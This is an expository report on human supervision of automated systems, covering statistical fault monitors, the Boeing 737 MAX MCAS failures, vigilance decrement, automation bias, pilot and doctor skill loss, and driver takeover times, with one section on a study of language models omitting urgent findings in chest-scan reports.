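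The usual remedy is to extend the model so that it also predicts the carry-over from one reading to the next, and to run the cumulative sum on what the model could not predict. Someone still has to check the false alarm rate against real data, because a calculated rate of one false alarm a year per monitor may be wrong by a factor of many thousands. A month of data from a thousand healthy monitors is enough for a useful check, because at that rate it should contain about 80 false alarms.

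The sum above detects only increases. A designer who also wants to detect decreases has to run a second sum, which halves the time between false alarms.

### Can a person check the computer?

When designers can specify a decision completely, as they can with a cumulative-sum test, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Designers often keep an operator on duty to make sure that the computer is working properly, but Bainbridge argued that nobody can do this in real time. The operator would have to make the same decisions at the same speed, and designers automated those decisions because people can't do that.

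The operator can still judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it isn't obvious whose decision should be followed when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The argument is convincing for detailed checks but less so for coarse ones, because recognising a bad answer can be much easier than producing a good one. A pilot who could not calculate the most economical route can still see that a proposed route passes through a mountain. Engineers can also check a computer thoroughly afterwards by recalculating every step from recorded data. Neither check helps an operator who gets a plausible alarm and has a second to respond. In the example above, the alarm comes after about 40 noisy readings, and the operator would struggle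 to tell by eye whether their average had really moved.

Bainbridge notes that a computer could make decisions by methods and at a speed that operators can follow, but this would give up some of the reason for using a computer. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

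A second computer can check the first at full speed. Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" for cases where an operator must notice a rare event quickly. This helps only if the second computer can detect a problem that the first misses. Whether it can depends on what each computer measures and whether the same event can disable both.

### Missing measurements, wrong sensors and shared causes

A residual can reveal a fault that nobody foresaw, because it changes whenever the system behaves differently from the model. However, the fault has to affect something the computer measures. A fan blade with a hairline crack may deliver exactly the predicted thrust until it breaks. In the German hospital case, where a syringe pump was loaded with the wrong drug, a flow check would have found nothing wrong because the pump ran at the programmed rate.

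People can use anything they notice, such as a burning smell or a passenger's remark, as well as knowledge that no designer thought to include. The National Research Council concluded that controllers with accurate, lasting information can clearly outperform automation on problems that need creativity or knowledge from a distant field. This strength helps people solve a problem once someone has noticed it, but it does little to make up for how poorly people notice rare events.

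The monitor can also raise a false alarm when a healthy system enters conditions that the model doesn't cover. If engineers built the engine model from flights in temperate weather, extreme cold may produce large residuals without a fault. The monitor detects a mismatch between the model and the measurements, which may come from the engine, the sensor or the model.

A monitor with a single sensor and no model cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a real emergency. With two sensors, it can detect that they disagree, but not which one is right. With three, it can reject the one that differs from the other two. This voting relies on the sensors failing separately. If ice freezes two of the three in the same position, the monitor will reject the only correct reading.

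Shared causes of this kind can undo most of the benefit of a backup. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. If 1% of the failures instead come from something that disables both sensors at once, such as ice or a cut in a shared power cable, both fail on about one flight in a million, which is 100 times as often. Computers that run identical software share any mistake in it, so adding more copies doesn't protect against it.

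Analysts cannot list every shared cause of failure in advance. The National Research Council gives the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to a New York air traffic control centre with a backhoe loader. The council doubted that any reliability analyst would have foreseen this, let alone estimated its probability. It therefore advised great caution about figures such as "0.997 reliable".

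### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. In both, software responded quickly to a wrong reading from a single sensor.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. These engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow when the aircraft was close to a stall. Boeing addressed this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operates when the pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is high. A wing stalls when this angle gets too large.

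The most detailed account of the design is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It is harshly critical, but it relies heavily on Boeing's emails and documents. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

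In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, "or is there some checking that occurs?" Three months later, Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do on either of the flights that crashed. At a review meeting in the same month, participants considered the possibility of a false high reading and decided that it did not require a redesign.

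Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such a failure. It assumed they would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure that pilots train for, and respond within four seconds. Boeing had evidence against this assumption from simulator tests in 2012. One of its pilots recognised and reacted to the problem in about four seconds, with help from teamwork, but another took more than ten and described the condition as "catastrophic". A review by several countries' aviation authorities later found no studies to support the official guidance on pilots' reaction times.

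Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had installed it the day before, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The same fault had appeared on the previous flight, when a different crew stopped MCAS by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. After landing, those pilots reported several problems but did not mention switching off the motor. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which should have shown that the two sensors differed, did not work on that aircraft, so the pilots could not report it to the mechanics, who needed it to identify the right repair.

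The flight recorder shows the 21-degree difference between the two sensors while flight 610 was still accelerating along the runway. A computer that compared them could therefore have found the fault before takeoff. A limit check on the left sensor might well have missed it, because a high angle-of-attack reading can be correct when an aircraft is close to a stall.

One wrong sensor also produced a confusing set of warnings. As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. The crew then got an alert that the two airspeed readings disagreed, followed by one that the two altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down 17 times in a little over four minutes, and the captain kept moving the stabiliser back. For much of that time the first officer was looking for and reading the checklist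 for unreliable airspeed. KNKT found that the crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabiliser. The multiple alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and frequent calls from air traffic control all made the aircraft harder to handle.

MCAS did what its designers had specified. Pushing the nose down was the right response to a dangerously high angle of attack, and the software could do it faster than either pilot. But the only protection against a wrong reading of that angle was the crew, who had to diagnose the fault within seconds, and the flight manual did not mention MCAS.

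The revised software compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees (FAA, 2022). The false reading on flight 610 was off by almost four times that. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and a limit on the stabiliser's movement leaves the pilots enough control to counter MCAS with the column alone. The alert for disagreeing sensors always works. The two flight control computers also check each other's stabiliser commands, and Boeing separated some of the wiring to reduce the risk of failures with a shared cause. The FAA concluded that no failure of the wider trim system now requires exceptional skill or an immediate response from the pilots.

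Comparing two sensors still can't show which one is wrong. When they disagree, MCAS stays off, which is acceptable because airliners rarely fly in the conditions where it is needed. But pilots need airspeed and stall warnings throughout the flight. US law therefore also requires what the Federal Register (2025) calls a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system". A synthetic value is one that a computer estimates from other measurements. It can serve as a third value when the two sensors disagree, and comparing it with each sensor gives a residual.

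According to *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (Choi, 2026), an article on Boeing's website, the system has passed all its certification tests. The legal deadlines start when the FAA certifies the 737-10, a longer version of the aircraft. In June, Boeing expected this to happen before the end of 2026. One year after certification, new 737 MAX aircraft will need the system or an equivalent. Three years after certification, all those in service will need it too.

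### Hazards that nobody asked about

An AI model that can interpret text and images doesn't need a separate formula for each hazard, and it can describe things its designers never listed. It might therefore detect faults outside the design. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether such models still report a serious hazard when their instructions concern something else.

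Shin wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each included a lung nodule, which was the subject of the task, and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models received each description with three different instructions. When told to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the urgent finding.

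The last result is the least surprising because the models were following an explicit instruction. The middle result is more worrying because a doctor could easily ask for a nodule work-up without meaning to exclude an emergency. Shin argues that an omission can do harm even when the model was following instructions, and that instructions affect people similarly. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added.

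Shin also tested three stronger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the urgent finding under either narrow instruction, but many of its responses were empty, so only nine of its nodule work-ups could be compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and the rate was still 96% when the model was told not to mention other findings and that doing so would count as a failure. Giving a model a narrow task therefore doesn't always make it omit the urgent finding. A more capable model won't necessarily omit it less often, since GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version.

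A test with images gave similar results. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the first four models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned either object, while the two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

The study's exact rates may not apply to real hospitals or to the newer models that the leading companies have released since Shin ran the tests in June 2026. The descriptions came from templates and stated the urgent finding in words, so the models did not have to find it in a scan. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers. Shin rescored only Haiku's answers with GPT-4o mini as the sole judge, and their main rates did not change. The comparison within each model is more convincing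 than the exact rates, because the same model reported the same finding when the instruction was broader.

Shin then tried a second model as a check. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on the 24 descriptions and missed the urgent finding every time. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It caught all 24. On 24 matched descriptions with no urgent finding, it raised three false alerts, a rate of about 12%. One disputed the advice about the nodule and two flagged the omission of minor statements, but none invented an emergency.

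A false-alert rate of 12% could still be a burden in routine use. If 1% of scans contained an urgent finding and the second model detected them all, 1,000 scans would produce 10 correct alerts and about 120 false ones. Someone would have to review about 130 alerts to find the 10 patients who needed urgent care.

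## Why do people lose track of a system while the automation is working?

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list four problems of being out of the loop. Operators miss events they are supposed to watch for, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the system's state, and forget how to control it by hand. The first three can develop within a shift, while loss of skill takes months. An accident report might describe any of them as lost awareness, but they have different causes. A break may help an operator who is tired from watching, but it does little for one who watched every reading without having to think about what the readings meant.

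### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long its airborne radar operators could keep a proper watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this with the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (2022). A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in small steps, one per second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

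Participants' accuracy at detecting skips fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reproduces early results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. The detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

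A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message an hour into the session, encouraging people to try harder, also did so for a while. Mackworth told another group, who also watched a second display, to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on that display entered a supposed danger zone. This made no difference, so knowing when the watch mattered most was not enough to keep people alert.

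Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job. The car steers and keeps its speed, while the driver watches for hazards the car cannot detect. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and press a button whenever they passed a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release about the study, reports that the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

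That last finding is at odds with the common idea that people stop noticing things because they are bored and have too little to do. The same team tested this idea in a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, announced in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Some drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and others every four. The vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others. Drivers detected hazards less well when the drives were busier and less predictable, the opposite of what we would expect if boredom were the cause. Over the 40 minutes, their ability to respond to the hazards fell by as much as 21%, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

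The researchers concluded that drivers were overloaded rather than underloaded. The evidence supports this better for overall detection than for its decline over time. Drivers with the harder task detected fewer hazards throughout, but their detection did not fall significantly faster. The decline also came almost entirely between the first ten minutes and the second. One possible reason is that 10% of the vehicles in the practice drive were dangerous, but only about 5% in the main drive. Drivers may have learned in the first few minutes that hazards were rarer than they had expected, and become slower to press the button.

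The task was also much more intense than ordinary driving. Each vehicle was visible through fog for only a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Even in the slower drive, a hazard appeared about every 75 seconds, whereas a real driver might go for weeks before the car makes a serious mistake. These experiments show that supervising a car can produce a vigilance decrement, but their percentages can't be used to predict how many hazards drivers will miss on a motorway.

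### Why detections fall

A drop in detections can have at least three causes. The operator may become less able to tell a signal from normal variation, more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or may simply stop watching for part of the time. Researchers try to separate these by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Signal detection theory, the standard method since the 1960s, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

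d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If people merely become more cautious, they report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, and d′ stays the same.

Suppose that an operator starts out detecting 85% of signals, with false alarms on 5% of the harmless events, and later detects only 75%. Each explanation predicts a different rate of false alarms:

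| What changed | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of the watch) | 85% | 5.0% |
| The operator is more reluctant to report | 75% | 2.2% |
| Signals have become harder to tell from harmless events | 75% | 5.0% |
| The operator is not watching for 12% of the time | 75% | 4.4% |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice. The follow-up driving study had 284 safely stopped vehicles in each ten-minute period of its faster drive, so the rows would differ by only one or two false alarms per period. Lapses in watching can also distort d′. In this example, it falls from about 2.7 to 2.4, which could be mistaken for a decline in eyesight or judgement, even though the operator was as good as ever while paying attention.

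This is one reason why psychologists still disagree about the vigilance decrement. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people only became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. Many researchers long thought both were right, with caution dominating when events came slowly and loss of sensitivity when they came fast. *The vigilance decrement* reports that recent work has challenged the claim about fast events. Many studies had so few false alarms that the rate could hardly fall further, which makes growing caution look like lost sensitivity. In the follow-up driving study, both detections and false alarms fell, so caution, lapses in watching or both probably played a part.

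### Mind wandering

People can stop monitoring a system while still looking at the display, because they are thinking about something else. To measure how often pilots do this, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator and interrupted them at intervals to ask what they were thinking about. At a higher level of automation, the pilots thought less about the task in front of them (27% of answers, compared with 50% at the lower level) and more about the flight as a whole, such as what would come next (56%, compared with 29%).

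Designers hope for this benefit because projection requires thinking ahead. But when the flight was going to plan, 21% of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when it was going badly. The figure reached 25% when they were not interacting with the automation.

The participants were professionals in a simulator who knew that researchers would ask about their thoughts, so the figures may well be higher for an ordinary night flight. A pilot whose mind has wandered can still notice a fault if a loud alarm sounds, but then has to work out what happened during the last few minutes as well as what is happening now.

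### Checking the automation less often

Operators in most control rooms and cockpits have tasks besides monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what happens when other tasks compete with monitoring. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

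In one experiment, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either about 56% or 87.5%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation detected about 33% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation kept changing. The changing system's average reliability was between those of the two constant systems, so the level of reliability alone cannot explain the gap. People apparently checked less when the automation's reliability stayed constant because they had no reason to keep reassessing it.

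When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected nearly all the failures, however reliable the automation was. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and half an hour was not too long to watch them. When participants also had to fly and manage fuel, they missed failures because their attention was on those tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, but checking reliable automation less is often sensible. Every glance at the automation takes time from something else, and the more reliable it is, the less often a glance reveals anything. The best interval between checks depends on the costs. Suppose that each check costs c, failures occur at a rate λ, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed costs L. If the operator checks every T seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second is

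c/T + λLT/2.

This is lowest when

T = √(2c / λL).

For example, suppose that a check takes two seconds away from other work, the automation fails once in 100 hours, and one second of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds of other work. The best interval between checks is then about 38 seconds. If the automation failed only once in 1,000 hours, the best interval would be about two minutes. An operator who checks every two minutes is therefore complacent with the first system but not with the second. The best interval grows only with the square root of the average time between failures, so automation that fails a tenth as often should still be checked about a third as often.

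Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an operator who samples every instrument as often as is ideal will sometimes be looking elsewhere. The 1993 experiment therefore shows that constant automation led people to catch fewer failures, but not that they checked too rarely. Showing that would require knowing how serious a missed malfunction was compared with a lapse in flying or fuel management. The 82% detection rate does show that people could have caught far more of the failures.

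Real operators also have to estimate the failure rate, usually from little evidence. Someone who has used a system for 300 hours without a failure can be only about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 hours, but it will feel almost perfect. Operators who decide how often to check the system based on that feeling will become complacent without deciding to take a risk.

The calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If a failure becomes irreversible after ten seconds, an operator who checks every 38 seconds will catch only about a quarter of failures in time. Checking more often could raise that share, but at some point the operator would be doing little else.

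### Following the machine's advice

Automation can also affect operators' judgement by telling them when there is a problem and what to do about it. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier call the resulting errors automation bias. Operators make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation didn't point it out. They make an error of commission when they follow the automation's advice even though other information, which they may not have checked, contradicts it.

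Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave wrong advice on six others. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

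Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on which events matter most. In a real aircraft, the events a warning system handles badly might well include the most dangerous ones, because designers are less likely to have foreseen them. The scoring probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because on the unannounced events even a wrong button press counted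 as noticing.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%, so excessive trust, which is how Kaber and Endsley describe complacency, does not easily explain the errors. People can believe that a machine is often wrong and still not check it. Waiting for a prompt took less effort than scanning four gauges, and it worked most of the time. Warning operators that a system makes mistakes may therefore change their beliefs more than their behavior. However, the students had no lives at stake, and a penalty for errors might have changed the result.

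### Watching decisions instead of making them

An operator who never looks away can still lose awareness. The classic evidence is an experiment that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. Participants had to make decisions in a car navigation task, with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. There were five levels of control:

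- In manual control, people decided without any help.
- With decision support, the expert system made recommendations that they could take or leave.
- With consensual control, it chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
- With monitored control, it acted unless the person vetoed the choice.
- With full automation, it decided and acted alone while the person watched.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to make the decisions unaided. People who had been watching full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working manually. Intermediate levels of control reduced the problem.

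Endsley and Kiris also asked questions about the situation to test different levels of awareness. People under full automation knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, so their perception had not suffered noticeably. But their comprehension of what those facts meant for the route was worse.

Poor vigilance or complacency does not easily explain this pattern, because people who had stopped looking should have missed the facts as well. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must compare the options and keep the reasons in mind, whereas someone watching a computer choose can take in the same facts without connecting them. Memory research has found a related effect, in which people remember words better if they produce them than if they only read them.

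The experiment supports this explanation by ruling out others, but it did not observe the mental process directly. The questions about basic facts may also have been too easy to reveal a small loss of awareness. Choosing a route in a laboratory is slower and safer than dealing with a failing engine, so the size of the delay is little evidence of how long a pilot would need.

The finding also conflicts with the aviation figures, in which about three quarters of awareness errors are failures of perception. Incident reports may mostly capture missed readings, because those leave the clearest traces. If a crew had every fact but understood the situation a little too slowly, their error might never have been counted as one of comprehension.

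People can lose track of a system even when they make the decisions themselves. In a later experiment by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The work was divided between student and computer in ten different ways. Three times in a session, the automation failed and the student had to work manually for a minute. Endsley reported in a 2000 talk that people were slowest to recover when they had been able to queue up tasks in advance for the computer. They had made those decisions themselves, but some time earlier, and had not followed the results as each box disappeared. Being involved at the time of the failure seems to matter, as well as who makes the decisions.

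### Feedback that disappears

Operators get some information only by doing the work themselves. A driver holding the wheel can feel that a tyre is soft or that the road has become slippery, because the car needs more steering or responds differently. A car that steers itself makes the same corrections, but the driver no longer feels them. Kaber and Endsley cite a real case similar to the earlier example of the failing left engine. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot's corrections hid the problem until it could no longer compensate. The aircraft then rolled over and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered.

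Manual procedures give operators feedback about the system. A pilot who navigates by hand has to select each radio beacon, check its identity and note when the aircraft passes it. These steps are tedious, but each one reminds the pilot where the aircraft is and gives a chance to notice a mistake. A flight management computer follows the whole route once the crew has entered it, so the crew no longer does these steps or gets the reminders they provide.

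The display that replaces them can be misleading. Endsley pointed out in the same talk that an airliner's navigation screen draws whatever route the crew has entered. The crew can see whether the aircraft is following that route, but a wrong route appears as the same magenta line as a right one. To find an error, they have to compare the screen with a paper chart, which may use different names for the same points, and they are least likely to do this when they are short of time.

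This loss of feedback is different from passive processing, although they often occur together. Better displays or a control wheel that moves with the autopilot can restore the missing feedback without giving the operator more to do, but they cannot make the operator think about a decision the machine has already made.

### Losing skill over months

The effects described so far can disappear after a rest or a few minutes of active control. Skills fade more slowly and take practice to restore. A pilot might be fully alert and understand the situation but still be unable to fly the aircraft well enough.

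Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, where they removed different amounts of automation and graded how well the pilots coped. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. But many struggled with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

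This suggests, but does not prove, that pilots keep some of their mental skills by following the automation closely, even when they are not flying. The researchers tested each pilot during only one period, so they could not show that anyone's skills had declined, and less able pilots may simply let their minds wander more.

Hand-flying skill can also decline without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours did. The two studies are compatible if pilots lose precision first and remain safe in ordinary conditions for much longer. A pilot with 15,000 hours may therefore be less ready to take over than we would expect, since most of those hours may have been spent supervising an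 autopilot.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced such a system. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

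Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the automation was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A loss of that size would matter, because an undetected adenoma may grow into a cancer before the next examination.

The study was observational, however, and the patients before and after were different people. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also less than they had found without it in the earlier period. In randomised trials, AI usually raises detection, so the low rate suggests that a harder workload or patients with fewer adenomas were part of the explanation.

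Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none, which would be closer to automation bias. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them on the same recorded examinations. Eye tracking during the test could show whether doctors who missed an adenoma had looked at it.

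## Why can an operator who takes over after a fault fail to regain control?

Even a rested and well-practised operator can fail at a takeover by running out of time. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right instruments, take in the readings, diagnose the fault, predict what it will do next, choose a response and carry it out. The system then takes time to respond. The takeover works only if

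noticing + looking + perceiving + diagnosing + predicting + choosing + acting + system response < time budget.

The time budget runs from the first usable warning to the last moment when harm can be prevented. People can save time by overlapping steps, for example by reaching for the steering wheel while looking up, but they can also lose time by having to repeat steps. If a pilot acts on a wrong diagnosis and the aircraft responds oddly, the pilot has to start diagnosing again in the time left.

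Suppose a car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) gives a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control, seven seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle 196 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², stops the car in 56 metres. If the driver can only brake, the brakes must therefore take effect within the first 140 metres, or five seconds. If they take effect one second too late, the car hits the vehicle at about 71 km/h. Driving researchers usually quote the time to the obstacle, here seven seconds, as the driver's time budget, which overstates the time available to start braking.

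### Why the warning comes late

Automatic control can mask a failure, so operators often get no warning for much of the time when they could have acted. Bainbridge warned that a worsening trend may become visible only once it is beyond control. Suppose a steadily worsening fault pulls an aircraft to one side. The autopilot counters the pull with larger and larger control movements and reaches its limit after five minutes. Fifteen seconds later, the aircraft has rolled too far for the pilots to recover. Pilots who watch only the heading and the wings see nothing unusual for five minutes and then have 15 seconds to act. An alarm that went off when the autopilot reached half its limit would give them 165 seconds.

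Bainbridge recommended that automation fail obviously. People under strain get worse gradually instead of stopping altogether, and engineers often list this as a human strength. Bainbridge thought designers should not copy it in computers, because a gradual failure is harder for the operator to notice.

In 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people, was at 41,000 feet when the outermost engine on its right wing lost thrust. Pilots normally counter uneven thrust with the rudder, but the captain did not. The autopilot masked the failure by holding the wings level while the captain concentrated on the engine. Once the autopilot was no longer in control, the aircraft rolled over and dived to 9,500 feet before the crew recovered. Everyone survived, although the forces peaked at 5.1 times gravity, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday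 19 February 1985*. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

That finding implies that the instruments showed the problem, so the autopilot had only partly concealed it. But a pilot flying by hand would also have felt the aircraft pulling to one side, which is much harder to miss than a reading. The delay also made the task harder. Crews train for the loss of an engine, and a 747 flies well on the other three. But by the time the captain had to fly by hand, the aircraft was slow, and when the autopilot disengaged, it lost the correction that had kept it level.

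### Knowledge that takes time to build

Bainbridge explained why operators cannot easily continue where the automation left off, a difficulty that makes a late warning more serious. Operators who control a plant by hand may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. They use the time to make predictions and decisions that they will need later. For example, they might work out that a tank will be full in ten minutes, or that the effect of a colleague's last adjustment has yet to appear. An operator who has to act at once after a long period of automatic control lacks this knowledge and must decide on minimal information.

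Bainbridge observed this but did not measure how much arriving early helped. The figure also applies only to slow systems, because a chemical plant may take hours to change, while traffic changes in seconds. A driver has less to keep track of, mainly the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and researchers have measured how quickly people can build this knowledge.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 young adults 24 animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from a car travelling at 28 m/s. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a view from above and marked each one's speed relative to their own car. Their layouts became more accurate as the clips got longer, but levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of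 relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A car at that speed travels 196 metres in 7 seconds and 560 metres in 20.

The 20-second figure probably overstates the time drivers need to recognise a dangerous difference in speed. None of the other cars was more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) faster or slower than the participant's own, and a car approaching that slowly is hard to spot in a mirror. Drivers would notice a car gaining on them at 50 km/h much sooner. Participants also had to remember every car, while a driver needs to know only about those that affect the next manoeuvre. But participants had nothing to do except watch and knew that a test was coming, whereas real drivers may have to put down a phone before they start looking.

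Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, repeated the test with 32 people and added a stationary car in the participant's own lane to some of the clips. This hazard made no major difference to how well people reproduced the traffic, except in the one-second clips, where they did worse, presumably because they were looking at the hazard instead of the mirror. Participants also had to decide whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Their awareness of the traffic had only a low to moderate correlation with the accuracy of these decisions.

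### Taking control before understanding

Drivers take control before they understand the traffic. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. One group drove by hand, one monitored the automation, and the other two read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car gave a takeover request.

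Of the drivers playing the game, the most distracting task, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds. It took 6 to 7 seconds for 90% to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds for 90% to have switched off the automation. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have glanced at a mirror and the speedometer. Some of them therefore drove for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going.

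Automation accounts for only part of this delay. People driving by hand, who got a warning at the same moment, made these checks at most about five seconds faster and still needed at least about seven seconds. A glance at a mirror is also only a rough sign of awareness.

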